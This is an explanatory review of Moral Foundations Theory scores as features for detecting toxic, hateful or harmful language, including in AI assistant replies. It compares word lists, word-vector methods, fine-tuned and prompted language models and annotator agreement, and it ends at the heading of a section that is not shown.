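# Moral foundations as features for detecting harmful language in AI assistant outputs, and how well such classifiers transfer between communities

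## Moral foundations, harmful language and what transfer means

Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) holds that people judge conduct through a handful of distinct concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists devised it to describe how moralities differ between cultures and political camps. Computer scientists later began to score posts and comments on each foundation and pass the scores to a program that decides whether the text is toxic or hateful. The same method could in principle check an AI assistant's replies. Anyone who builds such a detector needs to know whether moral scores add anything to simpler signals such as swear words, and whether the detector will transfer, meaning that if it works on one community's language it will also work on another's.

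### The foundations

Haidt and Joseph (2004) laid the groundwork in *Intuitive ethics*. They took five works on human universals, cultural variation and the behaviour of other primates, listed the social situations that people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad, and counted how many of the works mentioned each one. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity because so much traditional moral law regulates food, sex, bathing and the handling of corpses. They proposed that evolution prepares the mind to react to these four patterns with flashes of approval or disapproval. They mentioned group loyalty only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth pattern, although later accounts credit the essay with all five.

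In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) divided the five moral foundations into two groups. They called care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because they hold groups together. Across four studies, political liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five more evenly.

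The fullest statement of the theory came from Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*. They argued that the foundations are innate only in the sense that evolution supplies a "first draft" of the moral mind, which each culture then revises. They also insisted that the theory is descriptive. It only describes what people treat as right and wrong, so a high purity score does not mean that a text is morally good.

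Each foundation has a virtue pole, for upholding it, and a vice pole, for violating it. The definitions below follow *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese labelled for hate speech and moral content. The example sentences are invented.

| Foundation | Virtue pole | Vice pole |
|---|---|---|
| Care | *Care*: protecting or nurturing others. "She sat up all night with the sick child." | *Harm*: cruelty, or indifference to suffering. "He kicked the dog for barking." |
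| Fairness | *Fairness*: justice, rights and keeping to the rules. "Everyone who did the work got the same pay." | *Cheating*: exploitation, dishonesty or manipulation. "They copied her essay and took the prize." |
| Loyalty | *Loyalty*: solidarity with one's group. "We stood by the team when it was losing." | *Betrayal*: abandoning one's group. "He sold our plans to the other side." |
| Authority | *Authority*: respect for leaders, norms or tradition. "Listen to your grandmother." | *Subversion*: rebellion or disobedience. "Nobody has to do what that judge tells them." |
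| Purity | *Purity*: cleanliness, modesty or moral elevation. "He fasts to keep his mind clean." | *Degradation*: defilement, obscenity or corruption. "That film is filth." |

Some sources call purity "sanctity". The list of foundations is provisional. Haidt suggested liberty, a concern with resisting oppression, as a sixth foundation in 2012. Graham and colleagues said in 2013 that they expected their list to change, and a 2023 revision of the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality.

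Trager and colleagues labeled the ten poles separately because virtue and vice language often occur independently. A tweet can condemn harm without expressing care, for example. A vice label also describes what a text is about, not whether the writer does anything wrong. One tweet labeled "harm" in their collection reads "No one should suffer just because they're different."

### Kinds of harmful language

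The usual definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that the people who labelled Perspective's training data used a looser rule, under which either rudeness or the expectation that somebody would leave was enough. Many of the studies of moral features use Perspective as a baseline. Future work will have to replace it, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

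Offensive language is a looser term for anything readers find insulting, vulgar or demeaning, with or without a target. Hate speech is narrower. Trager and colleagues define it as offensive language against groups because of their social identity. Hartmann and colleagues also include attacks on individuals if they are based on a protected characteristic such as religion. "Your code is garbage and so are you" is toxic but doesn't attack anyone's identity. "Families of that religion should go and live somewhere else" is hate speech, though it contains no rude words. Swearing over a stubbed toe offends some listeners but is neither toxic nor hate speech.

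A harmful assistant output is a reply that abuses someone, or that would injure the user or others if acted on. Instructions for making a poison and confident, wrong advice about a medicine are both harmful, even when worded politely. Toxicity scores are little help in identifying such replies. Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models, and they criticise studies that report toxicity scores as evidence about safety without acknowledging this limitation.

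### Moral words, moral norms and harm

A text can use moral words, it can express or break a moral norm, and it can do harm. Discussions of moral features often run these properties together, but each occurs without the others:

- "The port authority publishes its timetable on Fridays" contains a word from the authority foundation. It expresses no norm and hurts nobody.
- "You don't read someone's diary while they're out" expresses a norm without any obviously moral word, and is harmless.
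- "Take six more tablets, the limit on the packet is only for children", from an assistant that has its facts wrong, could kill. It has no moral vocabulary and expresses no moral norm, and if the error is an honest one it arguably breaks none.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek compared 69 sermons from liberal Unitarian churches with 34 from conservative Southern Baptist ones, and found that the moral words a text uses don't always show which norms it supports. They counted words from a list of 295 words and word stems, sorted by foundation. One Unitarian preacher warned the congregation against letting any church or government authority tell them what to believe. This raised the authority count even though the preacher was rejecting authority. Loyalty words made up 0.52% of the Unitarian text and 0.22% of the Baptist text, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Raters then read the most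 influential words in context and scored each use from −1 (rejects the foundation) to 1 (supports it). The Baptists scored higher on loyalty, at 0.44 against 0.26 for the Unitarians, who often used words like "group" and "individual" to argue against group solidarity.

Harmless language can also contain violent words. Ehsani, Rezapour and Chatterjee (2024), in *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications*, trained toxicity classifiers on programmers' comments. Their best classifier flagged a developer who asked whether adding one circuit board meant they would "have to start killing off the rest".

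There is still reason to expect moral scores to help. Haidt and Joseph observed that people can teach racism by appealing to existing moral intuitions, stirring up disgust at a group's supposed dirtiness or anger at its supposed cheating. Trager and colleagues found that hateful tweets in their collection rarely lacked moral content. But plenty of harmless tweets have moral content too, so a detector that flagged every moralising text would catch most of the hate but raise so many false alarms that the hate would be hard to find.

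### Features, classifiers and how to measure them

A feature is a number computed from a text. Lexical cues are features that record whether particular words appear, such as swear words or slurs. A classifier turns features into a label, usually after training on examples that people have labelled. Most classifiers first produce a score, then flag the text if the score passes a threshold.

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful:

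| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 60 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) |
| Harmless (900) | 30 false positives (FP) | 870 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 60/90 or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, 60/100 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.63. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier labels correctly, here 0.93, which is only slightly above the 0.90 that a classifier would score by flagging nothing.

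The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells and suits unbalanced data like these:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}\approx 0.59$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the labels are no better than chance. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, is calculated from the scores before any threshold is applied, so the table alone does not determine it. AUC is the probability that a random harmful text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

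Many papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which can hide poor performance on harmful texts. Here the harmless class has an F1 of 0.96, so macro F1 is 0.80 even though the classifier misses 40% of the harmful texts. Precision also depends on how common harm is. If only 10 texts in 1,000 were harmful, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the classifier would flag about 39 texts, of which 6 would be harmful, and precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.15. This matters for published results because researchers often rebalance their data. Ehsani and colleagues, for instance, had 101 toxic and 1,496 non-toxic comments from the code-hosting site GitHub, and discarded most of the non-toxic ones to leave three for every toxic comment.

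### The two-step design and where transfer can fail

A detector of this kind usually has two parts. A moral scorer $m$, which may be a word list or a trained model, turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers $m(x)$, one for each foundation or pole. A decision rule $g$ then uses those numbers, often with other features $z(x)$, to label the text as harmful or not.

In the detector that Ehsani and colleagues built, $m(x)$ holds ten numbers, each measuring how close a comment's words lie in meaning to a list of words for one pole. The other features $z(x)$ number eight, among them the Perspective score, a politeness score and a count of swear words. One of the decision rules they tried was logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

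$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k\,m_k(x)+\sum_j v_j\,z_j(x)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training fits the constant $b$ and the weights $w$ and $v$ to one set of labellers' judgements of one set of comments. A large positive weight on degradation means that the language of disgust raises a comment's score for the label "toxic".

When the detector moves to another community, it can fail in any of three places.

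**The scorer makes errors on the new text.** Jargon, slang and irony produce wrong values of $m(x)$. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) describes poor generalisation across domains as a common fault of existing moral detectors.

**The foundations mean different things in the new culture.** The scorer may correctly detect loyalty in a text, but loyalty may mean something different in that culture. Haidt and Joseph distinguish loyalty to friends, which rests on reciprocity, from loyalty to chiefs and generals, which rests on hierarchy. Similarly, honour can mean integrity in one setting and chastity in another. A single "loyalty" score would average over such differences, and a weight learned in one culture would have no clear meaning in the other.

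**The community sets a different threshold for harm.** In this case $m(x)$ is right and its dimensions carry over, but $g$ is wrong. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people with personal experience of harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Even a perfectly accurate scorer would not determine whose threshold to use.

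All of these failures can cause the same drop in F1, but they need different fixes. A scorer that misreads jargon needs new training text, while a misplaced line between harmful and acceptable language needs harm labels from the community. If the dimensions differ, refitting the weights may fix the predictions, but the scores can no longer be interpreted as measures of the foundations they are named after.

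### The two claims

Much of the case for moral features rests on two claims. The detection claim is that moral scores detect harm better than lexical cues do. The transfer claim is that these scores carry over between communities because values are more stable than vocabulary.

The clearest source for the detection claim is research on open source software. *Exploring Moral Principles Exhibited in OSS* (2023) linked toxic behaviour in a small set of GitHub discussions to particular foundations and suggested using moral word lists to detect it. The same three researchers, Ehsani, Rezapour and Chatterjee, then built the detector described above and concluded that moral values are "more effective than linguistic cues" as features. However, they only added moral scores to a classifier that already used swear words, sentiment and the Perspective score, and never tested moral scores alone. Their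 experiment can therefore show that moral scores add something to lexical cues, but showing that they work better would require a head-to-head comparison.

Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) make the transfer claim most directly in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*. They argue that the words that mark hate speech depend heavily on language and culture, while moral categories "encode more stable normative structures". Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, likewise judge the theory well suited to multicultural applications. The claim is intuitively plausible, because a list of English slurs is useless on Portuguese text, whereas accusations that outsiders are dirty or treacherous appear in many places.

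MFT itself supports only part of this. According to the theory, people share a first draft of morality that cultures then revise, which is how it explains moral disagreement. The tweets that Trager and colleagues collected also differ by language, with text labeled "harm" making up about 41% of the words in the English portion and 6% in the Portuguese. Some of that gap surely comes from topic, since the Portuguese tweets date from a single political episode, the resignation of a Brazilian justice minister. A more basic difficulty is that scores are based on words rather than values, so they may vary between communities even if the values don't.

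## Scoring a text for moral content

A moral scorer can be anything from a list of words to a language model with billions of parameters. Word lists take little compute and anyone can inspect them, but they agree poorly with people's judgements of what a text is about. Trained and prompted models agree much better, though it is hard to say exactly how much because the people who supply the labels often disagree with each other.

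### Counting words

The oldest scorer is the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), the published form of the word list that Graham, Haidt and Nosek applied to sermons. It has about 325 entries. Roughly half are whole words and the rest are stems such as "venerat", which matches both "venerated" and "veneration". Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, set out the usual procedure. A program splits the text into words, looks each one up, and divides the number of matches for a foundation by the length of the text:

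$$s_f(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[w_i\in L_f]$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the text $x$, $L_f$ is the list for foundation $f$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the word $w_i$ is on the list and 0 otherwise. Researchers who want separate scores for virtue and vice use a separate list for each.

MFD 2.0 is much larger, with 2,104 words. Its creators started with typical words for each foundation, used a computer model of word meaning to find similar ones, and checked the candidates by hand. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* uses MFD 2.0 for its broader coverage and better validity, and reports an increase from about 32 words per category to about 210.

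The eMFD replaces yes-or-no membership with weights. Its creators gave American crowdworkers news articles, assigned each worker one foundation per article, and asked them to highlight the passages that expressed it. A word's weight for a foundation is the share of times that workers highlighted the word when they were looking for that foundation. For "suffer" and care, the weight is 0.32. Each of the 3,270 words has five weights, and a text's score is the average weight of its matched words:

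$$s_f(x)=\frac{1}{|M(x)|}\sum_{w\in M(x)}p_f(w)$$

$M(x)$ stands for the words of the text that appear in the eMFD, and $p_f(w)$ for the weight of word $w$ on foundation $f$.

The invented sentence "The police let the victim suffer" has six words. The MFD matches only "suffer", a care word. MFD 2.0 also matches "victim" (care) and "police" (authority). This example assumes that the eMFD matches the same three words with the weights below, which are all made up except the 0.32.

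| Word | Care weight | Authority weight |
|---|---|---|
| police | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| victim | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| suffer | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The three lists then give these scores:

| Word list | Care | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| MFD | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 |
| MFD 2.0 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| eMFD | (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.32)/3 = 0.27 | (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10)/3 = 0.17 |

The scores are on different scales. An MFD score is a share of words, while an eMFD score is an average weight, so a threshold that suits one list can't be reused for the other. All three lists need no training, take very little compute, and allow every score to be traced back to particular words.

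They also don't account for context. "The police did not let the victim suffer" means the opposite of the first sentence but has the same three matches. A list that separates the poles would still record harm, because "victim" and "suffer" are both vice words.

Matching is unreliable too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that MFD 2.0 contains "deify" but not "deified". Stems can match unrelated words. When they expanded the MFD in *MoralStrength*, Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri (2019) had to remove "caster sugar", which matched the stem "caste", and Churchill, which matched "church". The lists also differ in which words they include. Only 281 words appear in both the MFD and MFD 2.0, and 89.5% of the eMFD's words appear in neither.

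Some dictionary entries reflect stereotypes. For example, MFD 2.0 assigns "mother" to care and "father" to authority. Nguyen and colleagues scored 6,800 posts about family from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Posts mentioning a mother scored higher on care, and posts mentioning a father scored higher on authority. When they scored the same posts with their own trained model, they found no significant difference between the two groups.

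In the same posts, the raw number of matched words correlated with post length at $r$ = 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. The strong relationship disappeared when the researchers divided each count by post length, as both formulas above already do. Still, the 0.98 means that eMFD matches accumulate almost in step with the words of any post, probably because the eMFD contains many ordinary words. For example, "pocket", "drivers" and "income" all have high weights for care.

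Length distorts results when researchers count a text as "moral" if it has any matching word. One post of about 140 words, on a sister's addiction, counted as a post about authority because it contained the word "refuses". Dividing the number of matches by length creates a different problem for short texts, where one match in five words gives a score of 0.20. With the eMFD, a text with only one matched word takes on that word's weights, regardless of the text's length.

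Two other lists try to improve on the MFD. MoralStrength has about 1,000 words, and at least five crowdworkers rated each one on a nine-point scale from one pole of a foundation to the other, so a program can distinguish a strong harm word from a mild one. Araque and colleagues fed features from the list into logistic regression and reported an average F1 of 86% across six sets of tweets. The Rezapour lexicon, by Rezapour and Diesner, expands the MFD to about 4,636 terms and tries to separate different uses of a word by part of speech. Some papers abbreviate it as EMFD, but it is not the crowd-sourced eMFD.

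### Comparing word vectors

A word list misses every moral word that its makers left out. Garten and colleagues (2018), in *Dictionaries and distributions*, proposed a way round this called Distributed Dictionary Representations (DDR). It uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from large amounts of text, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. DDR averages the vectors of a few seed words for a foundation to get $c_f$, averages the vectors of the words in the text to get $c_x$, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

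$$s_f(x)=\frac{c_x\cdot c_f}{\lVert c_x\rVert\,\lVert c_f\rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means that the text is closer in meaning to the seed words.

The following example is purely illustrative. It uses two-dimensional vectors with invented values, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used 200 dimensions. Let the seed words for care be "suffer" at (0.9, 0.1) and "hurt" at (1.1, −0.1), which average to (1, 0). Let those for authority be "obey" at (0.1, 0.9) and "tradition" at (−0.1, 1.1), which average to (0, 1). The text is "Her wound aches". If "wound" and "aches" both lie at (1.0, 0.5) and "her" lies at (0.4, 0.8), the text averages to (0.8, 0.6), and its scores are:

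$$s_{\text{care}}=\frac{0.8\times1+0.6\times0}{1\times1}=0.80,\qquad s_{\text{authority}}=\frac{0.8\times0+0.6\times1}{1\times1}=0.60$$

Care scores highest although the text contains none of the seed words. If the text is extended to "Her wound aches when she walks", and the three new words lie at the same point as "her", the average moves to (0.6, 0.7), the care score falls to 0.65 and the authority score rises to 0.76. The text is no more about authority than before, but four ordinary words have outweighed the two that matter. Removing common words before averaging reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

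DDR can perform very badly in practice. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on a mixture of tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences, its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.59 depending on the foundation, barely above chance. The word lists scored 0.54 to 0.69, although the eMFD had an advantage because its creators had built it from the same news articles. DDR may have scored low partly because the researchers used one seed list per foundation, which put "kindness" and "cruel" together under care, whereas the detector that Ehsani and colleagues built for GitHub comments had a separate list for each pole.

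The choice of seed words also matters greatly. *The seven virtues of Samurai* (2026), a computational analysis of a classic on samurai ethics, therefore avoids DDR and uses contextualized construct representations instead. This method replaces the seed words with whole statements from a validated psychological questionnaire and compares them with the text using a language model that takes context into account.

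### Where the labels come from

Counting and DDR work without labelled texts, but researchers need such texts to train models and to test any scorer. Most labelled texts come from two collections.

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC) contains about 35,000 tweets in seven sets, on subjects such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. At least three trained annotators read each tweet and chose any of the ten poles that applied, or marked the tweet as non-moral.

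*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) introduces the MFRC, a set of 16,123 English comments from 12 Reddit forums on American politics, French politics and everyday life. The researchers trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then kept the five best to do most of the labelling. At least three people labelled each comment. They labelled equality and proportionality separately, and had an extra category, "thin morality", for moral judgements that fit no foundation. The annotators were more liberal than the average American and came from wealthier families.

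Moral language was too rare in these forums for random sampling, so the researchers scored every comment with DDR and took half of their sample from the top 5%. Moral content is therefore far more common in the MFRC than in ordinary Reddit traffic, and a scorer's precision will be higher on the corpus than in daily use.

The usual measure of agreement between annotators is kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement $P_o$ with the rate $P_e$ that chance would produce. Because kappa tends to be low when a label is rare, both corpora also come with a version adjusted for prevalence and bias, called PABAK. For a yes-or-no label the two are:

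$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad \mathrm{PABAK}=2P_o-1$$

Suppose two annotators check 100 comments for purity. They agree that 2 comments contain it and that 92 don't, and each flags 3 that the other doesn't. Their 94% agreement gives a PABAK of 0.88. Kappa is only 0.37, because two people who each flag 5% of comments at random would already agree about 90% of the time. PABAK can therefore be high even when the annotators agree on just 2 of the 8 comments that either of them flagged.

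Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, calculated PABAK for both corpora and for the highlighted news articles behind the eMFD:

| Collection | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (MFTC) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Reddit comments (MFRC) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| News articles | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

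The agreement score of 0.52 for authority on Twitter means two annotators gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Purity and loyalty have the highest agreement on Reddit, but both are rare there, so annotators are often agreeing about comments that plainly involve neither.

Since annotators disagree, researchers need a rule for combining their labels, and the choice of rule affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a tweet warning that somebody is engineering a race war in America. Two annotators labelled it "harm", and the third labelled it "care" and "fairness". A majority vote over the ten poles would keep only harm. If opposite poles such as care and harm are merged and one vote is enough, the tweet expresses both care and fairness. Nguyen and colleagues chose the one-vote rule because they thought annotators were more likely to miss moral content than to invent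 it. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues counted a label only if at least half of the annotators chose it.

A moral scorer's accuracy measures how well it reproduces the opinions of a few trained student annotators, combined under a particular rule. A scorer can match that combined opinion better than any single annotator does, so agreement between annotators isn't a strict limit on its accuracy. But because the labels are so noisy, a difference of one or two points between scorers is weak evidence of which is better at recognising moral content.

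### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on labelled examples. The model processes words in context, so it can learn that "did not let the victim suffer" differs from "let the victim suffer".

In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Saitis, Kalimeri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a widely used model from 2018, on labelled posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. MoralBERT scores each pole separately. Zangari and colleagues explain that some versions predict one label at a time and others predict all labels together, and that both kinds can use ordinary or adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second component predicts which dataset a post came from, and the main model learns to rely on features that don't reveal the dataset. On data like its training data, MoralBERT's average F1 was 11% to 32% higher than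 that of word lists, word vectors and GPT-4 without training examples.

Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer from five copies of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, one for each foundation. They pooled 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences and trained on 90% of them. Each copy converts a text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small final layer turns the list into a probability that the foundation is present. A single model with five outputs would have needed less computation, but its AUC was 10.7% to 19.3% lower.

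On the remaining 10% of the data, Mformer's AUC was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for logistic regression on sentence vectors. It did best on tweets and worst on news, where its AUC was 0.71 to 0.75. The researchers suspect the news labels caused the lower score, because they had marked every sentence that overlapped a highlighted passage.

The choice of scorer can also change a study's results. In posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness looked prominent when scored with MFD 2.0, but only loyalty was prominent when scored with Mformer.

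Mformer doesn't distinguish virtue from vice. Nguyen and colleagues left out this distinction because cultures draw it differently and because labelling it adds noise. This is a serious drawback for detecting harmful language, since a text praising kindness and a text celebrating cruelty can both score high for care.

CHARM, which Fu and Rizoiu released in September 2026, does separate the poles. It builds on Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters, and training happens in two stages. In the first, the model learns the five foundations from 30% of the data that Mformer used, together with MFTCXplain, the multilingual collection of tweets labelled for hate speech and moral content. Only small add-on components change, amounting to 0.56% of the model's parameters. In the second stage those components stay fixed, and CHARM learns the ten poles from MFTCXplain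 alone, with three additions:

- **Rationales.** The human annotators of MFTCXplain marked the words that justified their labels. CHARM learns to predict which words they would mark and gives those words more weight.
- **Cooperation scores.** A rival theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping family and respecting property. A word list scores each text on these seven, and CHARM combines the scores with its own representation of the text.
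- **Hate speech.** CHARM estimates the probability that the text is hate speech, and uses the estimate to adjust its representation before it scores the poles.

Fu and Rizoiu tested each addition by removing it. On the MFTC, F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.68 without the rationales, 0.66 without the cooperation scores and 0.64 without hate speech. A version with none of the three still reached 0.68, so the additions evidently depend on each other. AUC hardly changed, staying between 0.84 and 0.88 in all versions.

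A clearer benefit of the rationales is that users can check them. On MFTCXplain, the overlap between the words CHARM relied on and the words people had marked was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 without rationale training. Deleting those words lowered the model's confidence in the correct label by 0.25, so they influence the result.

Because CHARM has a hate speech component, its moral scores already include an estimate of whether the text is hateful. If adding these scores to a harm detector improves its results, the improvement could come from that estimate rather than from the moral content. A fair test of moral features would need a version of CHARM without the hate speech component.

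### Prompted language models

A general-purpose language model can score a text from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of prompting. The first uses five separate requests, each asking whether the text expresses one foundation. The second lists all five foundations in a single request and asks for a 1 or a 0 for each. *MoVa* used the probability that the model assigned to answering "1" as a score between 0 and 1.

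They ran both on the MFRC with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Asking about everything at once raised F1 for every foundation, by between 0.03 and 0.25. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. Adding definitions, worked examples, word lists or a request for reasoning did not improve results significantly further.

Chen and colleagues think that the single request helps because the foundations tend to occur together, so an answer about one is evidence about the others. They tested this with a method called a classifier chain, in which each prediction $\hat y_\ell$ depends on the text and on earlier predictions:

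$$\hat y_\ell=h_\ell(x,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{\ell-1})$$

In their version, the model still answered one question at a time, but each question included the answers for the other four foundations. F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.29, reaching about the level of the single request.

The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. The chain used four answers that came from the single request, the very method it was meant to explain. The two prompts also differ in wording. The separate questions are about whether a text "expresses" a foundation, while the single request is about whether it "involves" one, which is a looser test. The single request also opens with a statement that the text is related to morality. A model that answers "yes" more readily will miss fewer positives, and that alone could raise F1. The opening statement would be false for most everyday text, so anyone who reuses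 the prompt would need to check how often it leads the model to find moral content where there is none.

Moral scores may also be obtainable without prompting, from a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a text. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of 14 models. They averaged the activations for short scenarios about one foundation and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is a direction inside the model, and a new text's position along it serves as a score. MFRC comments that annotators had labelled with a foundation tended to score higher on the matching direction. The researchers also found narrower features linked to particular foundations, and pushing the activations along a direction shifted the model's moral judgements in predictable ways. They used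 the scores to study the models rather than to label texts.

### Language models against human annotators

Skorski and Landowska compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with the people who had labelled the data. They gave the models more than 100,000 texts from the MFTC, the MFRC and the eMFD's news articles, and asked about all five foundations in one request.

Instead of using a majority vote, they estimated how reliable each annotator was and weighted the votes accordingly. The model assumes that every text has a true label $z_i$ that nobody observes, and that each annotator $j$ has a personal rate of hits and errors $\theta_j$. For the annotations $y_{ij}$ of text $i$, the probability of each possible label $k$ is:

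$$P(z_i=k)\propto\pi_k\prod_j\theta_{jk,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common label $k$ is overall. Here is an invented example. Purity occurs in 20% of texts, and all three annotators wrongly flag 5% of the texts without it. One careful annotator detects 80% of real cases, and the other two detect 40%. If only the careful annotator flags a text, the weight for "purity" is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.058, and the weight for "no purity" is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.036. The probability of purity is then 0.058/(0.058 + 0.036), or about 61%, even though the majority said no.

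By this standard, the language models usually ranked among the top quarter of annotators. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of positives and negatives that an annotator labels correctly. On the MFTC, the models scored 76% to 90% depending on the foundation, compared with 67% to 75% for the average annotator. On the MFRC, the percentile ranks are coarse because only six people labelled the data.

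Averaged over all three collections, people missed 52.7% of the moral content and the models missed 19.4%, but the models raised more false alarms (16.1% against 10.1%). The gap in false alarms was sometimes much wider. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly found care or harm in 35.8% of the tweets without it, against 6.9% for people. An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and sided with the models in most cases. The review could not measure how much moral content the models had missed.

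The claim that language models outperform people needs some caution, because Skorski and Landowska treated each language model as one more annotator when they estimated the true labels. With only three or four people per text, the model's label helps determine which answer counts as correct. Their method also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, yet students who had the same training could easily miss the same things. The study gives good reason to think that human annotators miss moral content, which supports the one-vote rule behind Mformer, but it gives less reason to trust a language model's false positives.

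### Accuracy on familiar data

Fu and Rizoiu compared several scorers on the MFTC. The F1 scores are averages over the five foundations, with thresholds tuned on separate data:

| Scorer | Fine-tuned on the MFTC? | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mformer | Yes | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| CHARM | Yes, on a 30% sample | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| MoVa | No | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| MoralBERT | Yes | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Training on similar tweets clearly helps Mformer and CHARM. MoralBERT had the same advantage and still did no better than MoVa, so MoralBERT's reported lead over prompted models probably depends on the prompt and the test. Mformer does better than CHARM on tweets, but CHARM has the higher AUC on the other two sources they both trained on, with 0.91 to Mformer's 0.84 on Reddit comments and 0.83 to 0.72 on news. All of these figures come from text similar to the training data, and most scorers do worse on unfamiliar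 text.

The scores in the table are not fully comparable. Fu and Rizoiu ran the models themselves to get the F1 scores but copied the AUC values for the other scorers from Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues say each label required agreement from at least half of the annotators, whereas Nguyen and colleagues accepted a single vote. The 86% that Araque and colleagues reported for MoralStrength doesn't show that a word list beats a fine-tuned model, although it looks higher than anything in the table, because their test predates the training and test split that Fu and Rizoiu used.

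MoVa's result also comes from a small model that is now two years old. A current one may well do better, but newer models aren't always more accurate. When Skorski and Landowska tried the more recent GPT-5 mini on the news articles, it was less accurate than their three main models on every foundation.

Language and text length matter as well as accuracy when choosing a scorer. Most scorers work mainly in English, although *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* uses a Japanese MFD with 718 terms and *How social media expression can reveal personality* uses a Chinese one with 590. Mformer's training texts averaged 27 tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than a typical reply from an AI assistant. CHARM processes at most 128 tokens and Mformer about 510, and both ignore the rest.

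| Scorer | Cost | Transparency | Languages | Sensitivity to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFD, MFD 2.0 | Almost none | High: matched words are visible | English; the MFD also in Japanese and Chinese | One match can dominate a short text |
| eMFD | Almost none | High, but the weights are harder to interpret | English | Few matches make the score unstable |
| DDR | Low | Moderate: seed words are visible, vectors are not | Any with word vectors and seed words | Ordinary words dilute long texts |
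| Mformer | Moderate: runs five models | Low | English | Ignores text after about 510 tokens |
| CHARM | Higher: runs a model with 8 billion parameters | Moderate: marks the words it relied on | Mainly English; some Italian, Persian and Portuguese | Ignores text after 128 tokens |
| MoVa | A fee for every text, or the cost of running a large model | Low | Any the model handles, but tested mainly in English | Accepts long texts, but tested mainly on short ones |

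## Testing whether moral features improve harmful-speech detection

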